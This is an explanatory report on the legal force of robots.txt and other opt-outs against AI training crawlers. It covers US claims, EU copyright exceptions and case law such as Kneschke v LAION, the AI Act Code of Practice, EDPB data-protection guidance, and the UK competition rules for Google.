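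A false claim to honour robots.txt would be similar in some ways, since site owners choose their defences partly based on what developers say. But the FTC could fine Google only because Google was under an order not to mislead users after settling an earlier privacy case with the agency. A first deception usually leads to an order about future conduct. Site owners also can't sue under the FTC's statute, so they depend on the agency to bring a case.

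California's unfair-competition law allows private lawsuits, and Reddit's fifth claim against Anthropic partly tests whether that law can be used to enforce a developer's promise. Loeb & Loeb report that Reddit accuses Anthropic of publicly claiming to honour robots.txt while ignoring it on Reddit's site. Judge Thompson counted Anthropic's alleged misrepresentations among the features that distinguish the lawsuit from a copyright case, so a claim about a broken promise may escape copyright preemption more easily than one about copied posts.

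Reddit would still have trouble showing that it believed Anthropic. A company suing for deception under this law generally has to show that it relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Reddit's chief executive had already accused Anthropic of exploiting Reddit's content when the spokesperson gave the assurance about the block list. The losses Reddit describes, such as server costs and missed licence fees, come mainly from the scraping, not from trusting Anthropic's statement.

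Developers also control how much they promise. OpenAI's statement that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User gives site owners little to enforce when that program fetches a page. A company can withdraw a promise for future crawling by announcing a new policy, and a company that never made a promise faces neither kind of claim. If courts enforced these statements strictly, some developers would probably promise less.

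## When does EU copyright law treat an opt-out as binding?

In the EU, a site owner's refusal can make a crawler's copying unlawful even if the crawler's operator has made no promise and accepted no terms. The rule comes from the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. Member states must write the directive into their own law, so national courts apply local versions, such as section 44b of the German Copyright Act.

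### Mining is lawful until the rightsholder objects

Text and data mining means analysing digital material automatically to find information such as patterns or trends. Software usually has to copy a work before it can analyse it, so mining would normally require the copyright owner's permission. Title II of the Directive contains two exceptions for mining.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 is open to anyone and, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains, allows mining for any purpose, including profit. A company that relies on Article 4 does not have to pay the rightsholder. A Hamburg appeal court, quoted in heise's *AI Training*, called this "the result of the legislative decision" to exempt such uses from payment.

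Only Article 4 has an opt-out, which lawyers call a rights reservation. Its exception applies only if rightsholders have not "expressly reserved" the use of their works "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content.

Suppose the small newspaper is in Germany, owns the copyright in its articles, and believes that a commercial developer has trained a model on /archive/1998.html. A court would have to answer roughly these questions:

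1. Did the developer copy the article in the EU? European copyright law may not reach copying and training done entirely abroad.
2. Was the article lawfully accessible? A page that anyone can open normally is, but a page behind a paywall may not be.
3. Had the newspaper validly reserved its rights? If not, Article 4 covers copying for mining.
4. If it had, did the developer have a licence or another exception? If it had neither, it infringed the newspaper's copyright.

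Another exception, for temporary copies, is unlikely to help. Hamburg's regional court rejected this defence in a case about a photograph because the defendant had deliberately downloaded the picture to analyse it (LG Hamburg, 2024). Deleting the file afterwards did not make the copy temporary in the legal sense.

Under Article 4, a valid refusal takes away the developer's main defence. The Dutch government likewise told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that under its national version anyone who mines works without meeting the exception's conditions infringes copyright. A robots.txt line has no comparable effect in the United States, where a developer can claim fair use whether or not the copyright owner refused.

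### Research bodies need not obey

Robert Kneschke, the professional photographer who owned the photograph, sued LAION, a German non-profit that publishes a list of links to 5.85 billion images for AI training. LAION had built the list in the second half of 2021. It took web addresses and descriptions from an existing American dataset, downloaded the pictures, and used software to check whether each one matched its description. It discarded the poor matches and published links to the rest.

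One of the downloads was a watermarked preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited visits by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke asked for an order to stop LAION copying the picture for training datasets.

He lost in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. Both courts held that Germany's version of Article 3 protected LAION. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the appeal court reasoned that LAION's work counted as applied research because it used a methodical, verifiable process aimed at producing knowledge later. Commercial developers could also use the result, but LAION gave it to everyone free of charge.

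A research body loses this protection if a private company has a decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to the results. Kneschke alleged that a company had financed the dataset and that members of LAION's team worked for large technology firms. LAION replied that the company had lent it computing power but no money, and had received no special access. The appeal court found no decisive influence, according to its press release *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025).

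A clear ban in robots.txt would therefore not have helped Kneschke against LAION. A contract would not have helped either, because Article 7 of the Directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they contradict the research exception.

But LAION's protection does not cover everyone who uses its list. A company that follows the links and downloads the pictures makes its own copies and needs its own exception. In a passage quoted by Spawning, the regional court distinguished between creating a dataset, training a model on it, and using the model to make new images. A commercial developer would normally have to rely on Article 4 for its copies and check whether rightsholders had reserved their rights. Rightsholders have difficulty finding out that a developer has made these copies.

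### Can a sentence be machine-readable?

The Hamburg courts also considered whether the agency's ban on bots, written in ordinary English on its website, counted as a reservation under Article 4. German law recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, which is a stricter requirement on form than the one in the Directive's main text.

Kneschke argued that a machine, like a human reader, needs only legible text. He added that existing software, including WebOpt-Out, could recognise the clause. LAION replied that a reservation must contain coded information that software can process automatically, or at least a keyword such as "data mining".

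Recital 18 of the Directive, part of the introduction that explains the articles, gives Kneschke some support because it lists "terms and conditions of a website or a service" among machine-readable means. Terms in a coded format could still qualify under LAION's reading, but website terms are almost always written in ordinary prose.

LG Hamburg leaned towards Kneschke's view, but did not have to decide the point because the research exception applied. It thought it would be contradictory to let companies mine text to build AI models that understand language without expecting them to use such models to find reservations. In its view, whether a reservation was machine-readable depended on the technology available when the copying took place.

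The appeal court disagreed. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* explains that, in the court's view, machines must be able to interpret a reservation as well as detect it. Kneschke had not shown that machines in the second half of 2021 could interpret the agency's clause.

That date limits the ruling, because LAION did its downloading a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A rightsholder suing over pages copied in 2026 could easily show that current models can interpret a sentence banning bots. But the appeal court put the burden of proof on the rightsholder, so each rightsholder might need expert evidence about what software could do when the copying took place.

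In *AI and copyright*, González Otero, a lawyer at the firm Garrigues, gives the best argument against relying on language models to read such clauses. A model's reading of a clause is probabilistic, so nobody can verify that a developer complied. Crawlers also visit so many sites that even a small error rate is significant. Suppose a program reads the terms of 10 million sites, a tenth of which reserve their rights, and classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would miss 10,000 reservations and wrongly exclude 90,000 sites that had none.

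This is a good reason to prefer a coded signal, but a weaker reason to ignore written ones. In this example, a developer could exclude doubtful sites and lose little. Software can also misread robots.txt, as the *Consent in Crisis* audit did. Many artists who object to training have never heard of robots.txt, but they can state their objection in writing.

German and Danish courts have also disagreed about what counts as a valid opt-out. González Otero contrasts the Hamburg appeal ruling with *BoligPortal v. ReData*, in which a Danish court accepted a written policy on a public web page.

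| Ruling | What the rightsholder relied on | Was it a valid reservation? |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, regional court, 2024 | A ban on bots in website terms | Possibly, but the court did not decide |
| LAION, appeal court, 2025 | The same terms | No, on the evidence about 2021 |
| BoligPortal, Denmark | A written policy on a web page | Yes |
| HowardsHome, Amsterdam, 2024 | Robots.txt files naming certain AI bots | No, against a service they did not name |

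Kneschke has appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reported. The court plans to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). It could uphold the result based on the research exception alone, which would leave the meaning of "machine-readable" unsettled.

### Files that name only some crawlers

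The Amsterdam case shows that an opt-out can fail even when it is written in code. HowardsHome, a Dutch company that sells news alerts, processed up to 30,000 links a day from RSS feeds, according to TechnoLlama's *Can a Dutch case about RSS teach us anything about AI copyright*. RSS feeds are lists of new articles that websites publish for software to read. DPG Media and Mediahuis sued HowardsHome over its use of headlines, extracts and thumbnail images. The two groups control over 90% of the Dutch market for commercial online news, according to Wolters Kluwer's *DPG Media et al vs. HowardsHome*.

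HowardsHome relied on several exceptions, including the one for text and data mining. The publishers said they had reserved their rights. According to CMS's *DPG Media B.V., Mediahuis Nederland B.V., Mediahuis NRC B.V. v Knowledge Exchange*, HowardsHome replied that the publishers' robots.txt files excluded only certain AI bots and so were not a valid opt-out against its service. On 30 October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court dismissed all the publishers' claims and did not accept the files as a reservation of rights against HowardsHome.

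Under that approach, the small newspaper's file has different legal effects for different crawlers. Its GPTBot group reserves the newspaper's rights against OpenAI for the whole site except /press/. ExampleBot has no group of its own, so the file reserves rights against its operator only for /drafts/ and most of /archive/. If that operator mined today's front page, Article 4 would probably permit the copying.

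An owner who has listed every AI crawler it knows of has made its view of AI training fairly obvious, and one could argue that this is enough, because Article 4 is about reserving a *use*, not about excluding particular users. But a program that finds only GPTBot's name in the file cannot safely infer whether the owner also objects to a news-alert service, or even to a small developer's training crawler. It would have to guess the owner's purpose from the list, and the Hamburg appeal court was unwilling to assume that software could do that kind of interpretation in 2021.

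After the Dutch ruling, whether owners name individual crawlers or ban them all matters more than it does in the US. If owners only name individual crawlers, a new operator can argue that no reservation applies to it until they add its crawler's name.

### When the author does not run the site

Article 4 gives the right to opt out to the rightsholder, but only the person who runs a website can edit its robots.txt file. A newspaper that owns its articles is both rightsholder and website operator, but a photographer who sells through an agency can't edit the agency's robots.txt file.

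LAION argued that the agency, not Kneschke, had made the reservation in the Kneschke case. It cited an email in which Kneschke wrote that he lacked both the expertise and the money to declare one himself. *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), a commentary in a Dutch copyright journal, notes that the regional court thought a licensee could validly make a reservation. The appeal court reached a similar result by attributing the agency's reservation to Kneschke, because he had used the agency to market his pictures.

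This seems fair and useful to freelancers. The agency held only a non-exclusive licence, so a rightsholder can benefit from a site's opt-out without giving up control of the work. By the same reasoning, a newspaper's robots.txt should protect articles whose copyright stays with freelance writers. The reasoning is harder to apply when someone reposts a photograph without permission, since that person does not act for the photographer.

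A more common problem is a site that posts no opt-out. A photographer may want to opt out, but a customer who licensed the picture may display it on a site open to every crawler. Neither Hamburg court had to decide whether an opt-out on the photographer's own site would protect the copy on the customer's site.

The photographer can argue that Article 4 refers to reserving the use of "works", not of pages or addresses, so a reservation should apply wherever the crawler finds the work. But a crawler at the customer's site has no practical way to discover a refusal posted elsewhere. A court that wants software to be able to find and apply a reservation would probably protect only copies that have the signal attached or that the developer can match to a list of reserved works.

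Robots.txt does not cover works that circulate without a website, such as files sent by email or through a file-sharing service. González Otero warns that if the law recognised only signals tied to websites, opt-outs would work well for large publishers and badly for individual creators. A label inside an image file could travel with the file, unless someone removes the label.

### Is a rule about fetching a reservation of use?

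The case for treating robots.txt as sufficient is mainly practical. A crawler can find the file at a fixed address and apply its rules without understanding prose. Operators cannot easily claim ignorance of the convention, which a speaker at a meeting of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, called an industry standard of 30 years. Hahn (2025), in *Fachanwalt für Urheber- und Medienrecht Fortbildung 2025*, shows that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commits developers who sign it to follow the file. *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Hamburg appeal court contrasted the photo agency's prose with a protocol such as robots.txt.

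That contrast suggests how the court would treat the file but is not a ruling on it. None of the four decisions in the table involved a robots.txt rule that clearly covered the defendant's crawler.

A developer could object that a Disallow line doesn't show what the rightsholder wants on AI, because it refers only to fetching. It doesn't mention copying, mining or training, and the Directive requires an *express* reservation of a use. The line may also be a forgotten technical fix, like the ones Kahle complained about.

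LAION made a similar objection to the agency's terms, which mentioned neither data mining nor reproduction. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the appeal court still considered the clause broad enough to cover mining and rejected it only for its form. A ban on all automated visits includes visits for mining. If that is right, "Disallow: /" should also be broad enough, and it has the form that the agency's clause lacked. The argument is even stronger for a token such as GPTBot, because OpenAI tells site owners in its documentation to disallow it if they want to keep content out of training.

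The owner's motive should then matter less than it first appears, because Article 4 does not require rightsholders to give reasons and a developer's crawler can't detect them. Still, a court could reasonably rule either way on whether an old ban on crawling that nobody meant as a copyright notice "expressly" reserves any rights.

Robots.txt works less well for owners who want to permit some uses. Under Recital 18, a reservation for mining should not affect other uses of the work, but a Disallow line can block training without blocking search only if the crawler's operator offers a separate token for each.

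Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* argues that automated compliance needs a shared vocabulary of uses, so that every crawler interprets a refusal in the same way. Its author has a stake in this answer because he or she helps to edit a proposed vocabulary. But LAION took a similar position on appeal, saying that a restriction is machine-readable only if software can find it, understand it and classify it correctly, without a risk of misinterpretation. Software can easily find a Disallow line, but whether it can classify the line correctly depends on which uses the operator has said its crawler's name covers.

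A robots.txt file also shows a refusal only at the address a crawler visits and at the time of the visit, so a developer working from an old archive may never see it.

### Does the exception cover training at all?

All of this assumes that training counts as text and data mining. Kneschke argued that it does not, because mining uncovers information hidden in data, while training exploits the creative content of works and produces competitors to them. If he is right, developers need permission even when a site has not opted out in robots.txt.

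The Hamburg appeal court avoided the question. LAION's comparison of pictures with their descriptions was already a form of mining, so the court did not have to consider what other companies later did with the dataset. A Munich court was less favourable to developers in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, Germany's music collecting society, over song lyrics. It held that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not those made while training the model.

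The EU's Court of Justice now has a case on the subject, *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, including one with free news about Lake Balaton. It says Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When asked to summarise the article, Gemini added a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention.

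The company relies on a separate right that the Directive gives press publishers over online use of their publications, but Article 4 is an exception to this right too. A Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it decline to answer those two questions. He argued in CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) that there was no evidence Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication anyway. He added that the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works.

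That view supports the opt-out system, since rightsholders can withdraw from the exception, but it carries limited weight. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) calls some of its remarks on the hypothetical questions provisional, and it does not bind the judges. They have begun deliberating and have not announced a date for the judgment. If they follow the opinion, they will decide the case without ruling on training.

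A publisher with a perfect robots.txt file would face the same trouble with evidence as Like Company. Kneschke could show what LAION had copied because LAION published its dataset. Most developers don't publish theirs, and a reservation is of little use in court if the owner can't show that anyone ignored it.

Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that a publisher that leaves its articles open has silently agreed to let chatbots retrieve them. Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them in robots.txt may harm its own place in the search results. He reasoned that a publisher in that position has not agreed just because it hasn't blocked the bots. In the 2010 image-search ruling, the German court had expected the artist to exclude Google's search engine if she objected, but she would have given up only the use she was complaining about.

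In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) thinks the same fact undermines another part of the opinion. Szpunar wrote that publishers are in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel replies that a chatbot can use another publisher's article, while a publisher that disappears from Google loses most of its readers. Publishers may decide against using a legally valid opt-out if it would lose them that many readers.

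His criticism applies more to AI answers within Google Search than to training. A publisher can refuse training by disallowing Google-Extended, without losing its place in the search results. Courts have not yet tested whether that token counts as a machine-readable reservation, but Google would find it hard to argue that its software could not understand the token, since Google created it.

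## What do regulators require of AI developers?

Regulators can demand an AI developer's internal records and fine the company, while a newspaper that sues has to pay for the case and prove what the developer copied. European regulators can apply the EU's AI Act, data protection law and competition law to companies that train models on web pages. None of these laws mentions robots.txt, but official documents on how to comply with the AI Act and with data protection law do.

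| Law | Whom it covers | Who can impose a fine | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| UK digital markets law | Google, for general search | Competition and Markets Authority | 10% of worldwide turnover |
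| EU competition law | Companies with a dominant position | European Commission | 10% of worldwide turnover |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one is the limit.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Under Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover, in particular, how they identify and respect the rights reservations that the Copyright Directive allows. If a work has a valid reservation, developers "need to obtain an authorization from rights holders" before mining it, according to a passage of the Act quoted by Law360.

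Because the duty concerns the provider's policy, the Commission could act against an inadequate policy without proving that the company had copied a particular article. That would avoid the problem Like Company had in its case against Google. But a single missed opt-out doesn't necessarily show that the policy is inadequate.

The Act doesn't specify which signals a provider has to look for. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply, is more specific. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* explains that, under Measure 1.3, providers should use crawlers that respect robots.txt and potentially other recognised standards. The Code cites RFC 9309, so signatories also benefit from its defaults, which allow crawlers to access all of a site that has no robots.txt file.

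The commitment covers crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. A developer that downloads a finished dataset sends no crawler, so the commitment does not require it to check the robots.txt files of the sites in the dataset. Article 53 still requires the developer's copyright policy to cover such data, but the Code contains no comparable instruction for it.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not include the copyright commitments. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

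Companies that did not sign still have to comply with Article 53 and show the Commission in some other way that their policy is adequate. The Commission has said they can expect more requests for information. A policy of ignoring robots.txt completely would be hard to defend, since the file is the best-known machine-readable way to refuse crawlers on the web. But a non-signatory could argue that a particular Disallow line was an old technical fix rather than an express reservation of rights. A signatory has largely given up that argument, because it has promised to follow the file whatever the owner meant by it.

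Article 53 also applies to companies that train their models outside Europe. EU copyright law may not cover copying done entirely in the United States, but according to Recital 106 of the Act, anyone who puts a model on the EU market should comply wherever the training took place. Otherwise developers could gain an advantage by training in countries with weaker copyright rules. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot add duties to its articles. An American developer could therefore argue that a reservation under the Directive has no legal effect on copying in America, so its copyright policy doesn't have to cover reservations there. The articles of the Act don't clearly rule out that argument.

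The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider with turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. Any case about a copyright policy would still be at an early stage in December 2026, and a fine would not compensate a newspaper whose pages the provider had taken.

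Site owners may learn more from another duty in Article 53, which requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, larger providers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. A national newspaper would probably appear in the list if the provider had scraped its site, but a small local one might not.

### The unfinished list of opt-out protocols

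Robots.txt is the only opt-out format that the Code names. Signatories also promised to follow other machine-readable protocols once a European or international standards body has adopted them, or once rightsholders use them widely and have generally agreed on them with AI developers. The Commission is trying to bring about that agreement.

The European Commission opened a consultation on machine-readable opt-out protocols on 1 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Launches Consultations on the EU AI Act’s Copyright Provisions*. The candidate protocols came from an EU Intellectual Property Office study of the methods rightsholders already use. Open Future (2026), a think tank that replied to the consultation, quotes the Commission's plan to "compile a first list of the machine-readable opt-out protocols". Workshops were to follow, and SCL's *European Commission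 consults on protocols for reserving rights* reports that signatories to the Code would be invited by default. The Commission would then publish the list and review it at least every two years. CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* adds that the Commission would expect other providers covered by the Act to respect the listed protocols too, so Meta could not avoid them simply by not signing the Code.

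The consultation considered seven protocols. Among the protocols in circulation, Wolters Kluwer mentions two designed specifically for the EU's opt-out rule, TDMRep and TDM·AI, and two broader labelling systems, C2PA and IPTC PLUS, each with its own vocabulary. A crawler that reads only robots.txt would miss all four. For example, it would miss the TDMRep tag in the code of Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026), an article on a Spanish business site. The tag has the value 1, which reserves the publisher's rights over that page.

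CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, reports strong disagreement in the replies. Rightsholders have good reasons to want a long list of signals, since many don't control the sites where their work appears. Developers have reasons to want a short one, because they would have to find and interpret each additional signal on billions of pages and decide what to do when a page's tag conflicts with the site's robots.txt file.

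It is also hard for a new protocol to become widely used, as the publishers behind ACAP found when no major search engine would read their commands. No one could break that deadlock for ACAP. The Commission could break a similar one by listing a protocol before it is widely used, but the Code's wording suggests that agreement comes before listing.

The two sides still disagreed at a workshop in June 2026, and the Commission delayed the second workshop. The list remains unfinished. Meanwhile, rightsholders can still use other formats to reserve their rights under the Directive, and a national court may accept them, but the Code contains no specific promise to follow those formats.

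### Data protection: a different reason to stay out

News articles, forum posts and personal blogs contain many names, pictures and contact details. When a crawler copies them, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not anyone owns a copyright in the page, because it protects the people described in the data rather than the publisher.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* on 7 July 2026. In the draft, it advises private companies that collect training data to leave out "websites which clearly oppose the scraping of their content". It counts robots.txt among the technical measures that express such opposition, along with CAPTCHAs and ai.txt, a file similar to robots.txt for AI developers.

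The EDPB bases this advice on data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The connection is rather loose, because an owner's refusal is little evidence of whether a model needs the data, and owners disallow many pages only because they duplicate others. The advice makes more sense as a practical rule, since a developer has plenty of other pages to train on and can check robots.txt for a refusal before it collects anything.

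Robots.txt also affects whether a developer has a legal basis for collecting personal data at all. The EDPB thinks consent will seldom work, because a developer can't ask everyone who appears on the web. Developers therefore usually rely on "legitimate interests", which involves three steps:

1. The developer must have a lawful and clearly described interest, such as building a chatbot.
2. It must need the personal data for that purpose, with no equally effective and less intrusive alternative.
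3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

The site's restrictions matter at the third step because they affect what people can reasonably expect to happen to their data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a platform uses robots.txt and a CAPTCHA, and states that it does not allow AI developers to use its users' data. Those users cannot reasonably expect anyone to scrape their data for that purpose. In another example, an open platform does not ban scraping and warns users that their data may be scraped, so they can reasonably expect it.

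A robots.txt file on its own would probably carry less weight at this step than restrictions the platform had told its users about, as in the EDPB's example. The EDPB says restrictions affect people's expectations when people are aware of them, and few forum users ever open the file. The separate advice to leave out sites that object does not depend on what their users know.

The draft is clearer about sites that have posted no refusal. The absence of a robots.txt file "does not amount to consent within the meaning of the GDPR". In *Field v. Google*, a US court inferred permission from an owner who knew how to refuse and chose not to. That reasoning would make no sense for a person named in somebody else's article, who has no control over the site's settings.

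Suppose /archive/1998.html on the small newspaper's site names a witness in a criminal trial. The site's robots.txt disallows that page to ExampleBot, but the bot's operator copies it anyway. The witness could complain to a data protection authority, which could investigate, order deletion or impose a fine. However, the EDPB acknowledges that, with current techniques, developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. The newspaper has no such claim of its own, because a company's articles are not personal data about the company.

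The draft also covers bought and shared datasets, where most promises about crawlers don't apply. If a developer trains on data that another organisation scraped for its own purposes, the EDPB generally regards each as responsible for its own use, so the developer must find its own legal basis. Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* notes that businesses using another developer's model can also face enforcement if they fail to assess whether that developer processed personal data unlawfully.

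Respecting copyright opt-outs can also help a developer defend itself under privacy law. The EDPB describes a company that uses only openly accessible pages whose subjects clearly made the content public, leaves out works whose owners have opted out of data mining, limits what its model memorises and names its sources. Such a company will generally pass the third step.

### How much weight do the guidelines have?

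The EDPB's guidelines show how the national authorities intend to read the GDPR, but they don't add duties to it, and courts can disagree with them. A developer would not break the law just by ignoring robots.txt, but it would have to convince an authority that it had met the requirements on minimisation and legal basis in another way.

The text is also still a draft, and the EDPB took comments on it until 30 October 2026. That month, the board repeated the advice about robots.txt in a four-page summary. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, calls the summary the clearest signal of which parts the board considers operational. According to IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, major changes are unlikely in the final version.

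Hinfey, in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, questions how far a file built for robots can stand for "a human’s personal wishes". Hinfey is the chief legal officer of Zyte, which sells scraping services and would lose business if more sites were off limits. The objection is still a good one, because the person who edits robots.txt is rarely the person whose data is on the page, and may have added a ban to save bandwidth or to get a better price from an AI company. A site owner who signs a licensing deal and removes the ban has not asked the people in the site's articles whether they agree.

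Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and can't easily remove what a model has learned, but argues that the draft's requirements don't always take these limits into account. This criticism doesn't fit the advice on robots.txt, which a crawler can follow without knowing what a page contains.

A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons says that if platforms use measures such as robots.txt and make clear that they oppose AI training, others "cannot simply point to public accessibility of content as a justification". That is a fair reading of the draft, provided that the platform does both.

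National authorities have already enforced the GDPR against companies that scraped the web. In September 2024, the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces from online photographs. That December, Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over the legal basis for using personal data to train ChatGPT, and OpenAI challenged the decision in court. Both fines came before the EDPB's draft, and neither was for ignoring robots.txt.

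### Why is it hard to refuse a dominant search engine?

Most site owners can disallow GPTBot without losing visitors from Google. Disallowing Googlebot is riskier, because Google uses the pages it copies both for its search results and for the AI answers it shows above them. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, many publishers depend on Google Search for traffic and do not want to risk losing it.

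Suppose 1,000 readers a day used to reach the small newspaper through Google, and AI answers have reduced this to 700.

| What the newspaper does | What Google's AI answers use | Visits a day |
|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | Its articles and other sites' | 700 |
| Blocks Googlebot | Other sites' articles | 0 |
| Opts out of AI answers alone | Other sites' articles | 650 |
| Opts out together with all other news sites | No news articles | 1,000 |

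If the newspaper can opt out only by blocking Googlebot, it loses all 700 visits. If it can opt out without affecting its search ranking, it loses only the 50 visits from readers who clicked on its link inside the AI answer. Its threat to leave is then much more credible, which should help it negotiate with Google.

A newspaper loses by opting out alone, since Google can answer the same question from a competitor's article. Newspapers would all gain by opting out together, but agreeing to do so could break competition law. The Code of Practice only encourages companies with search engines to make sure that a training opt-out does not harm a site's place in their results, but a competition authority can require it.

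### The UK's requirement for Google

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct there. The CMA imposed the first of these rules on 3 June 2026, and its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains why.

Google must let publishers keep pages it collects for search out of its AI products. The controls must cover training and grounding, in Google Search and in other products such as Gemini. Google may not lower a site's ordinary search ranking because the owner used a control, and the CMA added a provision against retaliation in other countries. Google must also show publishers how often people see and click on their content in AI answers, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately.

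The CMA's first proposal did not cover fine-tuning for the AI features in search. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected material. During the consultation, publishers warned that Google could use it to get around an opt-out from grounding. Google objected that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost traffic, and that a control could make its ranking less accurate. It later confirmed that it could exclude pages withheld through Google-Extended from future fine-tuning of the models used only for AI answers in search. The CMA then added fine-tuning to the requirement.

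The CMA did not require Google to give publishers separate controls for training and grounding. Google argued that publishers would free-ride by staying in AI answers for the traffic while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. The CMA decided that more detailed controls were unnecessary and worried that they would be too complicated within search. Publishers therefore still can't use Google-Extended to let the Gemini app cite their articles while refusing training on them, although OpenAI and Anthropic offer separate tokens for search and training.

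Many publishers would have preferred Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, partly because they could then check their server logs. Google said this would be expensive and bring consumers no tangible benefit. The CMA thought separate crawlers could be an effective remedy but chose controls instead. Publishers therefore still have to trust what Google says about its copies, although the CMA has legal powers to demand evidence.

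The requirement doesn't make Google remove pages that it added to a model before the owner opted out. It also allows Google to use open-source datasets that contain opted-out pages, though Google may not get around an opt-out by, for instance, paying another company to crawl the site. If a research group's dataset holds the small newspaper's archive from 2022, the newspaper's opt-out doesn't stop Google from training on that copy. Publishers objected that the legality of some of these datasets is in dispute. The CMA answered that the datasets are available to anyone, and that it was concerned with what Google collects through its own crawling.

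Most of Google's duties took effect on 3 December 2026, so it is too early for a finding that Google has broken them. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers. It must send the CMA a compliance report every six months in the first year, and the CMA can investigate and fine it.

Google announced its opt-out switch on the day of the order and said it would extend the switch worldwide. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* called the result "a theoretical right", partly because publishers lacked the data to judge what they would lose by opting out. PPC Land noted that Google's first reports did not appear to include clicks. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that in November some publishers were still waiting for those figures before trying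 the switch. On 2 December, the day before the deadline, Merca2 reported that Google was giving click data to publishers worldwide.

Click data will show how many readers an AI answer sent to the newspaper, but not how many would have come without the AI answer. Controls for individual pages would let a publisher run a better test by withdrawing a random half of its articles from AI answers and comparing the visits to each half.

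The requirement applies only to Google. Google complained that it could face heavier restrictions than its close rivals in AI, and another respondent warned of two tiers of rights and obligations. The CMA replied that it was addressing problems caused by Google's position in search, and that copyright policy for all developers was a matter for the government. Limiting the requirement to Google is reasonable for AI answers in search, because a newspaper can refuse OpenAI without losing its Google traffic. But the requirement does not help a British publisher against a training crawler run by anyone else.

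### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Google in December 2025 under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position. It is examining whether Google used publishers' content for AI answers without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse while remaining in Google Search. Tim Cowen, a lawyer who advises groups that had criticised Google, told Reuters that the company "has broken the bargain that underpins the internet", DW reported, referring to the long-standing arrangement in which publishers let search engines use their pages in return for visitors.

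The part of the inquiry that deals most directly with training concerns YouTube. Uploaders must let Google use their videos for purposes that include training its models. Google does not pay them for this, and YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on the same videos. Robots.txt can't help uploaders, since Google controls YouTube's file and they have already accepted the terms.

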